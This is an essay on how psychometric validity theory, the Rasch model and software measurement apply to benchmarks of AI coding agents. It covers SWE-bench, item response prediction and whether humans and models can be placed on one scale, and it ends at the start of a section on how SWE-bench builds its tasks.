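# Measuring AI on open-ended engineering tasks: what psychology and software engineering can lend

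## What it takes to measure a capability

Researchers usually use a benchmark to measure what an AI system can do in software engineering. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and a system's score is the share of tasks it solves. Companies use these scores to choose coding tools, and regulators have begun to use them too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk. Companies and regulators who use scores this way are treating performance on a limited set of tasks as evidence of a general ability. Two older fields have studied when that inference is justified: psychometrics, the theory of psychological and educational testing, and software measurement, the study of how to assign numbers to programs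 and to the work of making them.

### From one passed test to a claim about ability

Suppose a user of a large open-source web framework reports that its date parser rejects a valid time zone. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools, receives the report and a copy of the code. It searches the files, finds a faulty condition, edits two functions and submits the change as a patch. The benchmark then tests the patched framework with a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. Every test passes, so the task counts as solved.

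Going from that result to the claim "this model can do software engineering" takes several inferences. The testing theorist Michael Kane built a method around such inferences. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) discusses four of them: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and the rule that turns a score into a decision.

Scoring turns what the agent did into a mark. The primer *Validation of educational assessments* describes the assumption behind this step as the score "adequately captures key aspects of performance". For the date parser, this means that a patch passes the tests if and only if it fixes the bug. The assumption fails if no test uses the time zone in the bug report. It also fails if the tests require one exact error message and a sound patch words it differently.

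Generalization extends a result from the tasks in the benchmark to all the tasks it could equally well have contained, which Kane calls the universe of generalization. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) describes this universe, for a school examination, as the range of tasks that the syllabus would reasonably have allowed. A single fixed bug is a sample of one task from such a universe. If *n* tasks are drawn independently and at random, and an agent solves a share *p* of them, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. With 500 tasks and the same share solved, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. But benchmark builders seldom draw tasks at random, and bugs from the same project tend to resemble one another, so the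 true uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives.

Extrapolation is the inference from performance on the test to performance in real work. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for an open-source project, reads vague bug reports, asks the reporters questions, weighs a fix against the next release and works with the code for years afterwards. Adding a thousand more bugs with ready-made tests would strengthen the generalization but not the extrapolation. Evidence for extrapolation has to come from how realistic the tasks are or from outcomes outside the test.

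The decision rule takes into account the consequences of errors. A solve rate of 90% may be high enough for an agent that suggests patches to a programmer but far too low for one that changes a payment system overnight without supervision.

A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was observed. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook requires a modest inference, while concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires a very large one. Similarly, "this agent fixes reported bugs in web frameworks" needs far less support than "this model can do software engineering", although people might cite the same score for both.

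The date parser also shows why engineering tasks are harder to score than examination questions. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, which a marker can check against a key. An open-ended engineering task has many acceptable solutions, several dimensions of quality and an incomplete specification. No key could list every acceptable patch, so benchmark builders test the program's behaviour instead. Two patches can pass the same tests even if one repairs the faulty condition and the other adds a special case for the single time zone in the bug report. The patches differ in how easy they are to read and in what they will break later, but they receive the same score. The bug report may also leave open whether the parser should accept old abbreviations, in which case whoever wrote the tests has decided, perhaps without noticing.

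Most of the evidence about AI on open-ended engineering tasks concerns software, where a computer can build and run the product within minutes. It is largely unknown whether the findings apply to bridges, circuits or engines.

### Reliability, validity and the evidence for each

Psychologists call a property like "software engineering ability" a construct, meaning that a test is meant to measure it but nobody can observe it directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Applying that description to AI means replacing "people" with "models" or "agents", and that replacement has to be justified.

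Reliability is the extent to which a score stays the same when the graders, the runs or the sampled tasks change. A grader here is whatever decides the score, be it a test suite, a person, or a model that applies a rubric. Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Software Metrology*, write an observed score as

*X* = *T* + *e*ᵣ + *e*ₛ

where *T* is the true quantity, *e*ᵣ random error and *e*ₛ systematic error. Their example is a coach who times a sprinter with a stopwatch. The coach's thumb is sometimes early and sometimes late, and the average of many runs removes most of that error. If the coach always stands halfway down the track, the viewing angle makes every time slightly too short, and no amount of averaging helps. Classical test theory expresses reliability as the share of variance in the observed scores that comes from the true scores, Var(*T*)/Var(*X*). An agent that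 fixes the date parser on Monday and fails on Tuesday contributes random error. A test suite that rejects every patch with an unexpected error message contributes systematic error, and it can do so with perfect reliability.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, according to the joint *Standards* of the three American professional bodies for testing, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016). A benchmark can therefore be valid only for particular interpretations and uses. Its scores may support a ranking of agents on small bug fixes but not a forecast of how many programmers a company needs.

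Psychologists gather several kinds of evidence for validity. Content evidence comes from comparing the test items with the domain of interest. Cronbach and Meehl describe the tester as defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. A benchmark of only bug fixes would be a poor sample of software engineering, which also includes design, code review and deciding what to leave out.

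Evidence on response processes comes from watching how test-takers reach their answers. Cronbach and Meehl report that one researcher studied a navy aptitude test this way and found that it involved two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to read the record of its steps and see whether it located the fault or made a change that happened to pass the tests.

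The pattern of successes across items gives evidence about a test's internal structure. If the test measures one ability, its items should correlate with one another. Benchmark builders could easily miss Cronbach and Meehl's caution that high internal consistency may lower validity, because near-identical items agree very well while covering very little. Correlations support a test's validity only where the theory of the trait predicts them.

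Criterion evidence links test scores to an outcome outside the test, called the criterion, such as a maintainer's decision to merge a patch. Validity is called concurrent when the test and the criterion coincide in time, and predictive when the criterion comes later. A criterion can be worse than the test, however, as when a busy maintainer rejects a good patch. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Later, as Cronbach and Meehl describe, when three teachers were disappointed in a child with an IQ of 135, psychologists questioned the teachers' judgment. Similarly, the mercury thermometer replaced the sense of touch as the standard for temperature.

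Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is weak or no agreement with measures of other constructs. If scores on a bug-fixing benchmark correlate as strongly with the ability to follow formatting instructions as with other measures of bug fixing, it is doubtful that the benchmark measures bug fixing.

Two problems threaten any such measurement. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out parts of the construct, as a benchmark of bug fixes leaves out design. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, such as one agent's failure to install a software package. Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough bounds on the irrelevant share. Suppose that theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test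 of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation is the share of variance in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that does require creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share. The relevant share then lies somewhere between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, but few AI benchmarks come with even so rough an estimate.

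They also discuss coaching, which is relevant to models trained on tasks much like those in the benchmark. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual functioning at school, a test whose scores rise with it is still a valid measure of that functioning. But the rise is evidence against the test's validity if coaching improves test-taking and leaves schoolwork unchanged. A higher score after training could reflect either case, and only performance outside the test can show which.

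### Three accounts of what validity is

Psychologists agree on most of these kinds of evidence but disagree about what the evidence is meant to establish. Three accounts have had the most influence.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that relate constructs to one another and to things people can observe. The laws may be statistical, and at least some must involve observable quantities. In their example, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. This correlation can be used to predict sweating without deciding what X measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone else can claim that it measures academic ambition, and more results are needed to decide between them. In the example, X also correlates .68 with an established anxiety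 scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results rule out ambition and are consistent with anxiety.

A network of laws about software engineering ability might include the laws that more capable agents solve more unfamiliar bugs, need fewer rounds of review, and perform closer to their usual level as the code base grows. When such a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the data alone. Users of the test must also accept roughly the same network. If one company defines "engineering ability" as writing correct code and another also includes knowing which features to refuse, evidence that convinces one may not convince the other.

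Critics commonly object that psychology has never had nomological networks precise enough for this work. Borsboom, in the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, calls what it does have "nomological sketchwork". Cronbach and Meehl largely conceded the point in 1955, when they wrote that psychology works with crude, half-explicit formulations, but they held that even a vague network gives a construct whatever meaning it has. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes that theorists turn from nomological networks to pragmatic theories and treat evaluating a theory and validating a test as separate activities.

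Samuel Messick and Kane shifted attention from the construct to the interpretation. In a 1989 definition that Borsboom quotes, Messick called validity "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on test scores. Kane turned this into a procedure. The tester first writes down the whole argument from performance to conclusion, including its assumptions, then checks whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether each assumption is plausible. For the date parser, the steps of that argument are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. The method suits practical questions well because a critic can point to the step that fails.

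Critics of this account of validity think it covers too much. Messick counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, replies that support for what a score means and support for what people do with it are incompatible concerns that need different methods. *The end of construct validity* raises another objection, using the example of phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed burning bodies gave off. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, the paper argues, then interpretations of phlogiston measures were valid while the theory stood and became invalid when chemists refuted it, even though phlogiston never existed.

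Borsboom's own account starts from that intuition. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the measurement outcomes. In the dissertation, Borsboom contradicts most textbooks by concluding that validity does not come in degrees, that it belongs to the test rather than to an interpretation, and that low reliability does not make a test invalid. A shaky thermometer, for example, still responds to temperature. On this view, much of the literature has confused validity, a property of a test, with validation, the activity of finding out whether a test has that property. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores and stop relying on correlations with other attributes.

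For the date parser, an experimenter might withhold the bug report and run the agent again. If the agent produced the same patch without knowing what was wrong, something other than diagnosing the reported fault would explain its success, most likely memory of the published fix.

A drawback of the causal account is that it requires the attribute being measured to exist. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that anyone can yet say what it means for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than behave in ways that resemble reasoning. Researchers who examine how models work internally have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models and also notes a proposal to combine all three accounts.

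In many cases the choice makes little difference. A memorised patch is bad evidence on every account, because it breaks the expected link between old and new tasks, undermines the generalization, and means that memory rather than ability produced the result. The accounts differ on scores that predict well for unknown reasons. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks and cares only about what the score predicts. Kane's method can support that use if the prediction holds up. Borsboom would say that the employer has a useful predictor that isn't known to measure anything. A predictor may be enough for a company that buys one agent for one kind of work. A regulator who wants to know what a model could do in circumstances that nobody has tried needs more than a correlation from past cases, since the correlation may not hold in those circumstances.

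### Entities, attributes, metrics and scales

Software measurement starts with more modest distinctions, some of which correct common mistakes in talk about AI. In *Making Software Metrics Useful*, Tempero and Ralph (2026) insist that people measure attributes of entities, never the entities themselves.

An entity is the thing under study. In the example the patch is one entity and the agent that wrote it is another.

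An attribute is a property of an entity. Length and readability are attributes of a patch, and ability is supposedly an attribute of an agent.

A metric is a procedure for assigning a number to something. Ralph and colleagues give the example of counting semicolons as a metric for the number of lines in a Java file, excluding comments.

By these definitions, the test suite's result in the date parser example is about the patch, but the claim is about the model. The patch also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs its steps. Changing the harness can change the patch even if the model stays the same.

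The representation condition, a term that Tempero and Ralph take from the textbook by Norman Fenton and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger, states when a metric is any good. The numbers must order entities as a direct comparison of the attribute would order them. If *a* ≽ *b* means that *a* has at least as much of the attribute as *b*, and *m* is the metric, the condition reads

*a* ≽ *b* if and only if *m*(*a*) ≥ *m*(*b*).

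A tape measure meets the condition for the length of boards, because the board that sticks out when two are laid side by side also gets the larger number. Tempero and Ralph's counterexample is someone who notices that rocky gardens are hard to manage and decides to rate gardens by counting rocks. The count correlates with something relevant, but it is easy to find two gardens where the better one has more rocks. They reach the same conclusion about cyclomatic complexity, a widely known metric that counts the independent paths through a piece of code. It meets the condition for the number of paths but not for complexity. A function that returns the name of a month through twelve plain branches has more paths than one with three tangled nested conditions, yet most programmers would call the month function simpler.

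An AI agent's ability is hard to measure because people can't compare two abilities directly. Two maintainers can look at two patches side by side and say which they would rather have, so we can check a metric for patches against their judgments. Borsboom raises this difficulty against the whole representational theory of measurement, which starts from relations that people can already see and so takes for granted the validity that a psychologist has to establish. For an agent's ability, we can at best infer that the condition holds from many comparisons of the agent's products.

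Even a metric that orders entities correctly may not support all the arithmetic people do with it. Measurement theorists classify scales by which statements stay true when the numbers are replaced with others that represent the entities equally well.

| Scale type | What the numbers support | Harmless change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Naming | Any relabelling that keeps categories distinct | Bug categories: 1 for security, 2 for display. Swapping the codes changes nothing. |
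| Ordinal | Ordering | Any change that keeps the order | Bug severity from 1 to 4. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not twice as bad. |
| Interval | Comparing differences | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Temperature in Celsius. A rise from 10 to 20 equals one from 20 to 30, yet 20 is not twice as hot as 10. |
| Ratio | Comparing ratios | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Working time. Four hours are twice two hours, in minutes as well. |

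Comparing averages of ordinal numbers can give a result that depends on which numbers we chose as labels. Suppose one program has two bugs of severity 3, and another has one bug of severity 1 and one of severity 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first program looks worse. If we relabel the top severity from 4 to 10, which keeps the order intact, the averages become 3 and 5.5, and the second program looks worse even though neither program has changed.

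An agent whose benchmark score rises from 20% to 40% has solved twice as many tasks, but that doesn't mean it has twice the ability. Without a model of how ability and task difficulty produce success, the scores can at most rank agents by ability. The Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, would give an interval scale for ability if it fitted the data.

### One best metric or several indicators

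Software researchers have tended to respond to a bad metric by proposing a better one. Tempero and Ralph say this has produced competing metrics, often slight variations on their predecessors, none of which covers the breadth of the attribute engineers care about. They recommend borrowing the method psychologists use with personality questionnaires, in which a researcher collects several indicators of one construct and estimates the construct from the variance they share, using a statistical method such as factor analysis instead of a plain average. For code complexity, the indicators might be the number of paths, the depth of nesting and the intricacy of the conditions. Cyclomatic complexity is useless as the sole measure of complexity but would be useful as one of several indicators. Any new metric should also correlate more strongly with other metrics of the same attribute than with metrics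 of a related attribute such as size.

Sjøberg and Bergersen (2022), in *Construct Validity in Software Engineering*, likewise treat a construct as a concept that researchers can measure only through indicators. They count three threats to construct validity: a poor definition of the concept, indicators too few or too narrow to span it, and indicators that systematically misrepresent it. Use of the term "construct validity" in the software engineering literature grew sevenfold between 2000 and 2019, but understanding seems to have grown more slowly. In *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023), they examined 83 articles about experiments with human participants. All 83 had a passage on construct validity, but 40% discussed no actual threat to it. Of the 36 articles that defined the term, 24 used it inconsistently with their own definition. The two researchers made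 these judgments together, so there is no independent check on them, and they favour a narrow definition that other methodologists would dispute.

Indicators of a capability should cover the whole concept and also share variance, but these requirements can conflict. Suppose that agents that write correct patches are no more likely than others to write secure ones. Security is part of good engineering, so a set of indicators that omits it underrepresents the construct. But a factor analysis would give security almost no weight, because it shares little variance with the other indicators. One remedy is to treat engineering ability as a sum of separate parts, but then somebody has to choose the weights, because they can't be derived from the data. Another is to report security as a separate construct, measured by several indicators, without combining it into a single score.

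## A programming test for professional developers, and the same model applied to AI

Psychologists measure one construct through several indicators. Programming skill can be measured the same way, by giving people several tasks and estimating the skill that explains their results. Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå (2014), in *Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill*, did this with 65 professional developers from eight countries, who solved 19 Java tasks over two days. They wanted to replace the proxies that employers and researchers mostly use, such as education, years of experience and multiple-choice knowledge tests. They used the Rasch model to turn the results into a scale of skill, and AI researchers now also fit this model to the results of coding agents.

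### How the test scored time and quality

The psychologist John Anderson found that errors on one set of programming problems were the best predictor of errors on another, according to an extract from the 2014 paper on a Telkom University staff website. This suggests that a stable skill affects performance on many tasks. But performance includes at least speed and correctness, and a fast developer may get a task wrong that a slower one gets right.

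Bergersen and colleagues combined time and quality into ordered scores. In an invented example, a task gives 0 points for an incorrect solution, 1 for a correct one that took more than half an hour, 2 for a correct one within half an hour and 3 for a correct one within fifteen minutes. According to another extract at Telkom University, a developer with 2 points must have met the requirements for 0, 1 and 2 but not those for 3. In the example, speed matters only if the solution is correct, so a wrong solution in five minutes gets 0 points. The test's designers have to set that priority in advance. An employer who needs rough prototypes might reasonably prefer a nearly correct program in five minutes to a perfect one in an hour, and would then need a different scoring rule.

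The points are only ordinal, so adding them up doesn't by itself give a scale on which differences mean anything.

### The Rasch model and what would refute it

The simplest Rasch model covers tasks that people either solve or fail. It gives the probability of success as

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *β*))

where *θ* is the person's ability and *β* the difficulty of the task. The odds of success are *P*/(1 − *P*), and their logarithm is *θ* − *β*. Its unit is called the logit. A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it.

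In a hypothetical example, two developers have abilities of 0.5 and −0.5, and three tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1.

| Task difficulty | Chance of success, ability 0.5 | Chance of success, ability −0.5 | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 2.72 |

The stronger developer's lead is about 20 percentage points on the easiest task, 24 on the middle one and 20 on the hardest. In log-odds the lead is exactly 1 every time, because the difficulty cancels:

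(*θ*₁ − *β*) − (*θ*₂ − *β*) = *θ*₁ − *θ*₂.

If the model is right, it measures ability on an interval scale, so a difference of one logit in ability has the same effect on the odds of success whichever tasks the test contains.

Ability cancels in the same way when we compare two tasks. Among developers who solved exactly one of the two easier tasks in the table, the odds that it was the easier of the two are *e*^(0 − (−1)) = 2.72, a probability of 73%. This figure is the same for strong and weak developers, so researchers can compare the tasks without knowing how able the developers were. Rasch called this property specific objectivity.

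Bergersen and colleagues used the polytomous version of the Rasch model for their ordered scores, in which each additional point has its own difficulty. Testing programmes such as PISA, the OECD's international student assessment, have also used Rasch models.

Data can also refute the 73% prediction. If the figure were 90% among strong developers and 40% among weak ones, no pair of difficulties could explain both results. This could happen, for example, if one task needs a trick that most experienced programmers know and the other needs only patience. Strong developers might then find the first task easier and weak developers the second, so a single number couldn't describe each task's difficulty.

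*Evaluation of Source Code with Item Response Theory* (Berges and Hubwieser, 2015) lists three requirements of the model. The items must measure one construct and have specific objectivity. They must also be locally independent, which means that among people of equal ability, success on one item doesn't change the chance of success on another. Two versions of nearly the same question violate this requirement, and so does an item that teaches people how to solve the next one.

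Berges and Hubwieser's own study shows how much such checks can remove from a test. They analysed programs by 321 computer science freshmen in Munich and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it contained a loop. Discarding overlapping and trivial questions left 33. Removing those that didn't seem to measure the same construct as the others left six, and they dropped one more because it was too similar to another. The remaining five cover such things as calling a constructor and using an inheritance hierarchy that the student had created, but not loops, arrays or if-statements. A scale made from these five items may fit the Rasch model well, but it leaves out much of what a beginner has to learn, a problem known as construct underrepresentation.

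The model's fit is also less certain than Berges and Hubwieser suggest. When they split the students by prior programming experience, they found no significant difference between the two groups' item difficulties (likelihood-ratio test, *p* = 0.5). But for the six-item version they report two goodness-of-fit statistics, 62.1 and 139.4 with 13 degrees of freedom, and call both non-significant. Both are well above the usual 5% threshold of about 22.4, so unless there is a misprint, the model should be rejected.

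Bergersen and colleagues judged the internal properties of their own test to be satisfactory. They reported that its scores correlated with external variables as they expected from theory.

### Does the score agree with anything outside the test?

Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019), in *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, later used the same method with 104 developers from two companies, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. The developers attempted five tasks, three of which came from the earlier calibrated set. The easiest was to add a function to a program for a coffee machine, and 96% solved it, typically in 8 minutes. The hardest was to fix a bug in a laboratory ordering system and extend the program, and 15% solved it, typically in 39 minutes.

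Measured skill correlated only weakly with the usual signs of a good programmer. The table gives the rank correlation for each sign and its "hit rate", which is how often using that sign to pick the more skilled of two developers gives the right answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Indicator | Correlation with measured skill | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Company's grade (junior, intermediate, senior) | 0.14 | 57% |
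| Years as a software developer | 0.28 | 60% |
| Years of Java programming | 0.31 | 62% |
| Self-rated general programming skill | 0.29 | 65% |
| Self-rated Java skill | 0.27 | 64% |

Of the developers their companies classed as senior, 26% scored in the lowest quarter, compared with 13% of the intermediates. Clients paid about 20% more for each step up in grade. The median junior in one company scored −0.02, close to the median senior's 0.12 in the other company.

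Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the indicators are poor guides to skill, which assumes that the test measures skill well. Someone who trusts the companies' judgment could read the same correlation of 0.14 as evidence against the test. A senior developer may earn the title by handling customers, planning releases and working without help, and the five tasks involve none of these. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have used the grades to express experience or independence. Five short tasks also leave considerable random error in each score, which weakens every correlation in the table. To decide between the two readings, researchers would need a better criterion, such as how much rework each developer's code needed over the following year.

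Researchers can check the internal workings of a scale built with the Rasch model quite well, but even for people, the scale's relation to professional work remains uncertain. That uncertainty also applies to AI agents, for which several of the model's assumptions are harder to meet.

### AI agents in place of the developers

Bergersen and colleagues could name the population they were interested in, professional Java developers. It is much less clear what population an AI model belongs to. In *Position*, a paper arguing that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, many of them derived from a few pre-trained ones. Some researchers pick a handful of prominent models, and others analyse thousands. They also disagree on whether a model is one test-taker or a population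 of them, because it can answer the same question differently each time.

The Rasch model offers a partial answer. If specific objectivity holds, comparisons between tasks don't depend on which models took the test, so an unrepresentative sample does little harm. But researchers can check this only for the models they have. A new training method may make some hard tasks easy for next year's models and leave others as hard as before, and the old difficulty estimates would then no longer apply.

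Testing related models also makes the effective sample smaller than the number of agents tested. Two developers may have read the same textbook, but two versions of one language model share most of their training and probably many of their mistakes. Survey statisticians use a formula to account for a similar problem, when people from the same household give similar answers. If *n* test-takers come in families of *m*, and results within a family correlate at *ρ*, the effective sample size for an average is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Sixty agents in families of six, with a correlation of 0.5, provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. Treating all sixty as independent therefore makes the standard error for task difficulty too small.

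Tasks may also depend on one another. Many coding benchmarks take several tasks from the same software project, and an agent that can't install the project's dependencies will fail all of them, whatever its ability. But agents are easier to test than people in one respect. As Sühr and colleagues note, each evaluation of a model can start fresh, so the experimenter can prevent the learning between tasks that Berges and Hubwieser had to test for.

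A test of ability also assumes that nobody has seen the tasks before, but public bug reports and their fixes can end up in an AI model's training data. If only one company's models have memorised a task, the Rasch model can reveal this, because those models succeed on it more often than their other results would predict. If all the models have memorised it, its estimated difficulty falls and the fit statistics look normal, even though the task no longer measures engineering ability. Detecting this kind of contamination requires new tasks written after the models were trained, or experiments such as the one with the withheld bug report.

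Finally, the time a developer takes reflects personal skill, but an agent's running time depends on the hardware and on how many copies run in parallel. Applying the developers' time limits to agents would therefore measure computing speed along with skill. Human working time can still be used to measure how hard a task is, as the AI evaluation group METR does.

### Can people and models share one scale?

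Companies often compare a model's score directly with human scores. Such a comparison needs measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues define, following the psychometrician William Meredith, as

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*).

Here *X* stands for the answers to the test, *ξ* for the trait, *g* for the test-taker's group (people or models) and *F* for the distribution of answers. The equation means that people and models with the same amount of the trait have the same distribution of answers. In the Rasch model, this requires each task to have the same difficulty for people and models.

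Two of Jørgensen and colleagues' tasks can illustrate how the model could fail when applied to AI. Developers solved the coffee machine task 96% of the time and the laboratory task 15% of the time. Suppose a group of AI agents solved them 90% and 80% of the time, to use invented figures. The agents would be slightly worse than the developers on the first task and far better on the second. Shifting the whole group up or down the ability scale can't reproduce that pattern, so there would be no single answer to how much better the agents are. Which group a test favoured would depend on its mix of tasks like these.

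Sühr and colleagues give two reasons to expect such failures. The first is population mismatch. Test designers estimate the properties of their questions from a human sample, and those properties may not carry over to a language model. The second is construct mismatch, meaning that the trait may not exist in models or may take another form. They compare giving a model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

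Sühr and colleagues take their worked example from a personality test. One item, whether a person "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in the answers (0.60²). They then gave the test to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 100 times. The loading fell to 0.25, and the trait explained only about 6% of the variance. They also had to exclude 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answer to each never changed.

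The example shows that one can't read GPT-4's answers as a human personality profile. It is weak evidence about models in general, because all 100 sets of answers came from one model. Asking one person the same questions a hundred times would also produce variation that has little to do with how people differ. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and they leave open what a representative sample of models would be. Programming tests also differ from personality tests because a working patch has some value whoever wrote it, whereas agreeing with a statement about oneself matters only as a sign of something else. A company can therefore count how many tasks an agent solves without settling whether it has human-like skill. It needs invariance only if it claims that the agent is "as good as an intermediate developer", which implies that the agent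 would also perform like one on other work.

Invariance can fail between models too. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions with 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. A company that trains its model further on legal texts can raise the average score, but few people would say this raises the model's general intelligence. The same could happen if a company trained a coding agent heavily on one web framework used in many of a benchmark's tasks.

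They nevertheless accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. In image recognition, researchers who rebuilt two famous test sets found that the models ranked in the same order, although their accuracy changed. But Sühr and colleagues note that this stability depends on the models having trained on the same data, and competing commercial models are trained on different data.

### Predicting whether an agent will solve a task

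One can reply that item response theory (IRT), the family of models that includes the Rasch model, doesn't need a human trait. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, avoid the population mismatch by estimating difficulty only from AI agents' results. They then test whether the estimates predict new results.

They used public results from four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro ask agents to resolve real issues in software projects, Terminal-Bench 2.0 has tasks in a computer terminal, and GSO asks agents to make programs run faster. Ge and colleagues give an agent's language model and its harness separate abilities:

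*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ*ₘ + *θ*ₛ − *β*))

where *θ*ₘ belongs to the language model and *θ*ₛ to the harness. This lets them link benchmarks that have few agents in common, because the same language model often appears on several of them with different harnesses. It also assumes that a good harness helps every model equally, in log-odds. On the results they had, this version predicted almost as well as one with a separate ability for every combination. They warn that the assumption may stop holding as companies train models together with specialised harnesses.

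To predict the difficulty of a task that no agent has tried, Ge and colleagues had a language model rate each task on 15 features, such as how much specialised knowledge it needs and how easy the solution is to verify. They gave the model the problem statement, the project's code, the tests and the reference solution. They then used a regression to predict difficulty from the ratings. Other versions of the method used embeddings, either alone or with the ratings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

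They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The simple rule in the table below predicted results on new tasks from the agent's average success rate, results for new agents from the task's, and results on new benchmarks from the language model's. The ceiling is an IRT model fitted to the same results it was predicting.

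| What was new | Benchmark | Simple rule | Ge and colleagues' prediction | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
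| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

*For new tasks and whole benchmarks, the prediction shown uses the ratings alone.*

For new agents, meaning untried combinations of a language model and a harness that each already appeared in the data, the predictions covered 80% or more of the distance between the simple rule and the ceiling. The method can't predict anything for a newly released language model, which is often the one a buyer wants to know about. For new tasks, the predictions covered about half of the distance on SWE-bench Verified and about a third on the other benchmarks. For a whole new benchmark, they covered somewhat more than a third, and Ge and colleagues recommend treating those predictions as a rough first estimate.

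The predictions can also make testing cheaper. An average run of an agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. Ge and colleagues tried adaptive testing, in which a program uses the results so far to choose the next task, preferring tasks on which the agent's estimated chance of success is close to 50%. They started from the predicted ability of each of 30 held-out agents. Before any tasks were run, the average error was 0.79 on the ability scale. That is a large error, since it changes the odds of success by a factor of about 2.2, but testing with random tasks needed about ten tasks to get that close. After roughly 40 tasks, the methods did equally well.

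An AUC also leaves parts of the Rasch model untested, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Predicted chances of 60% and 70% would score as well as 10% and 90% if the order were the same. The ceiling in particular is not independent confirmation, because its model was fitted to the same results it predicts. Checking the Rasch model's assumptions would require something like the test on pairs of tasks, run separately for strong and weak agents or for different companies' models.

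Good predictions don't show that *θ* measures engineering ability either, and Ge and colleagues' comparison of information sources gives some reason for doubt. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based only on the problem statement gave an AUC of 0.786, and adding the code, the tests and the reference solution raised it to 0.845. Part of this gain may reflect real engineering difficulty, such as a change that touches many files, but some could come from tests that check for behaviour the problem statement doesn't mention. Such a task would have a high difficulty in the Rasch model, even though a good engineer who followed the instructions would also fail it.

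## SWE-bench and its successors: what they claim to measure and what their tests accept

Some of the difficulty that Ge and colleagues estimated for SWE-bench Verified may come from its tests. Programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, not to grade AI agents.

### How a merged change becomes a task

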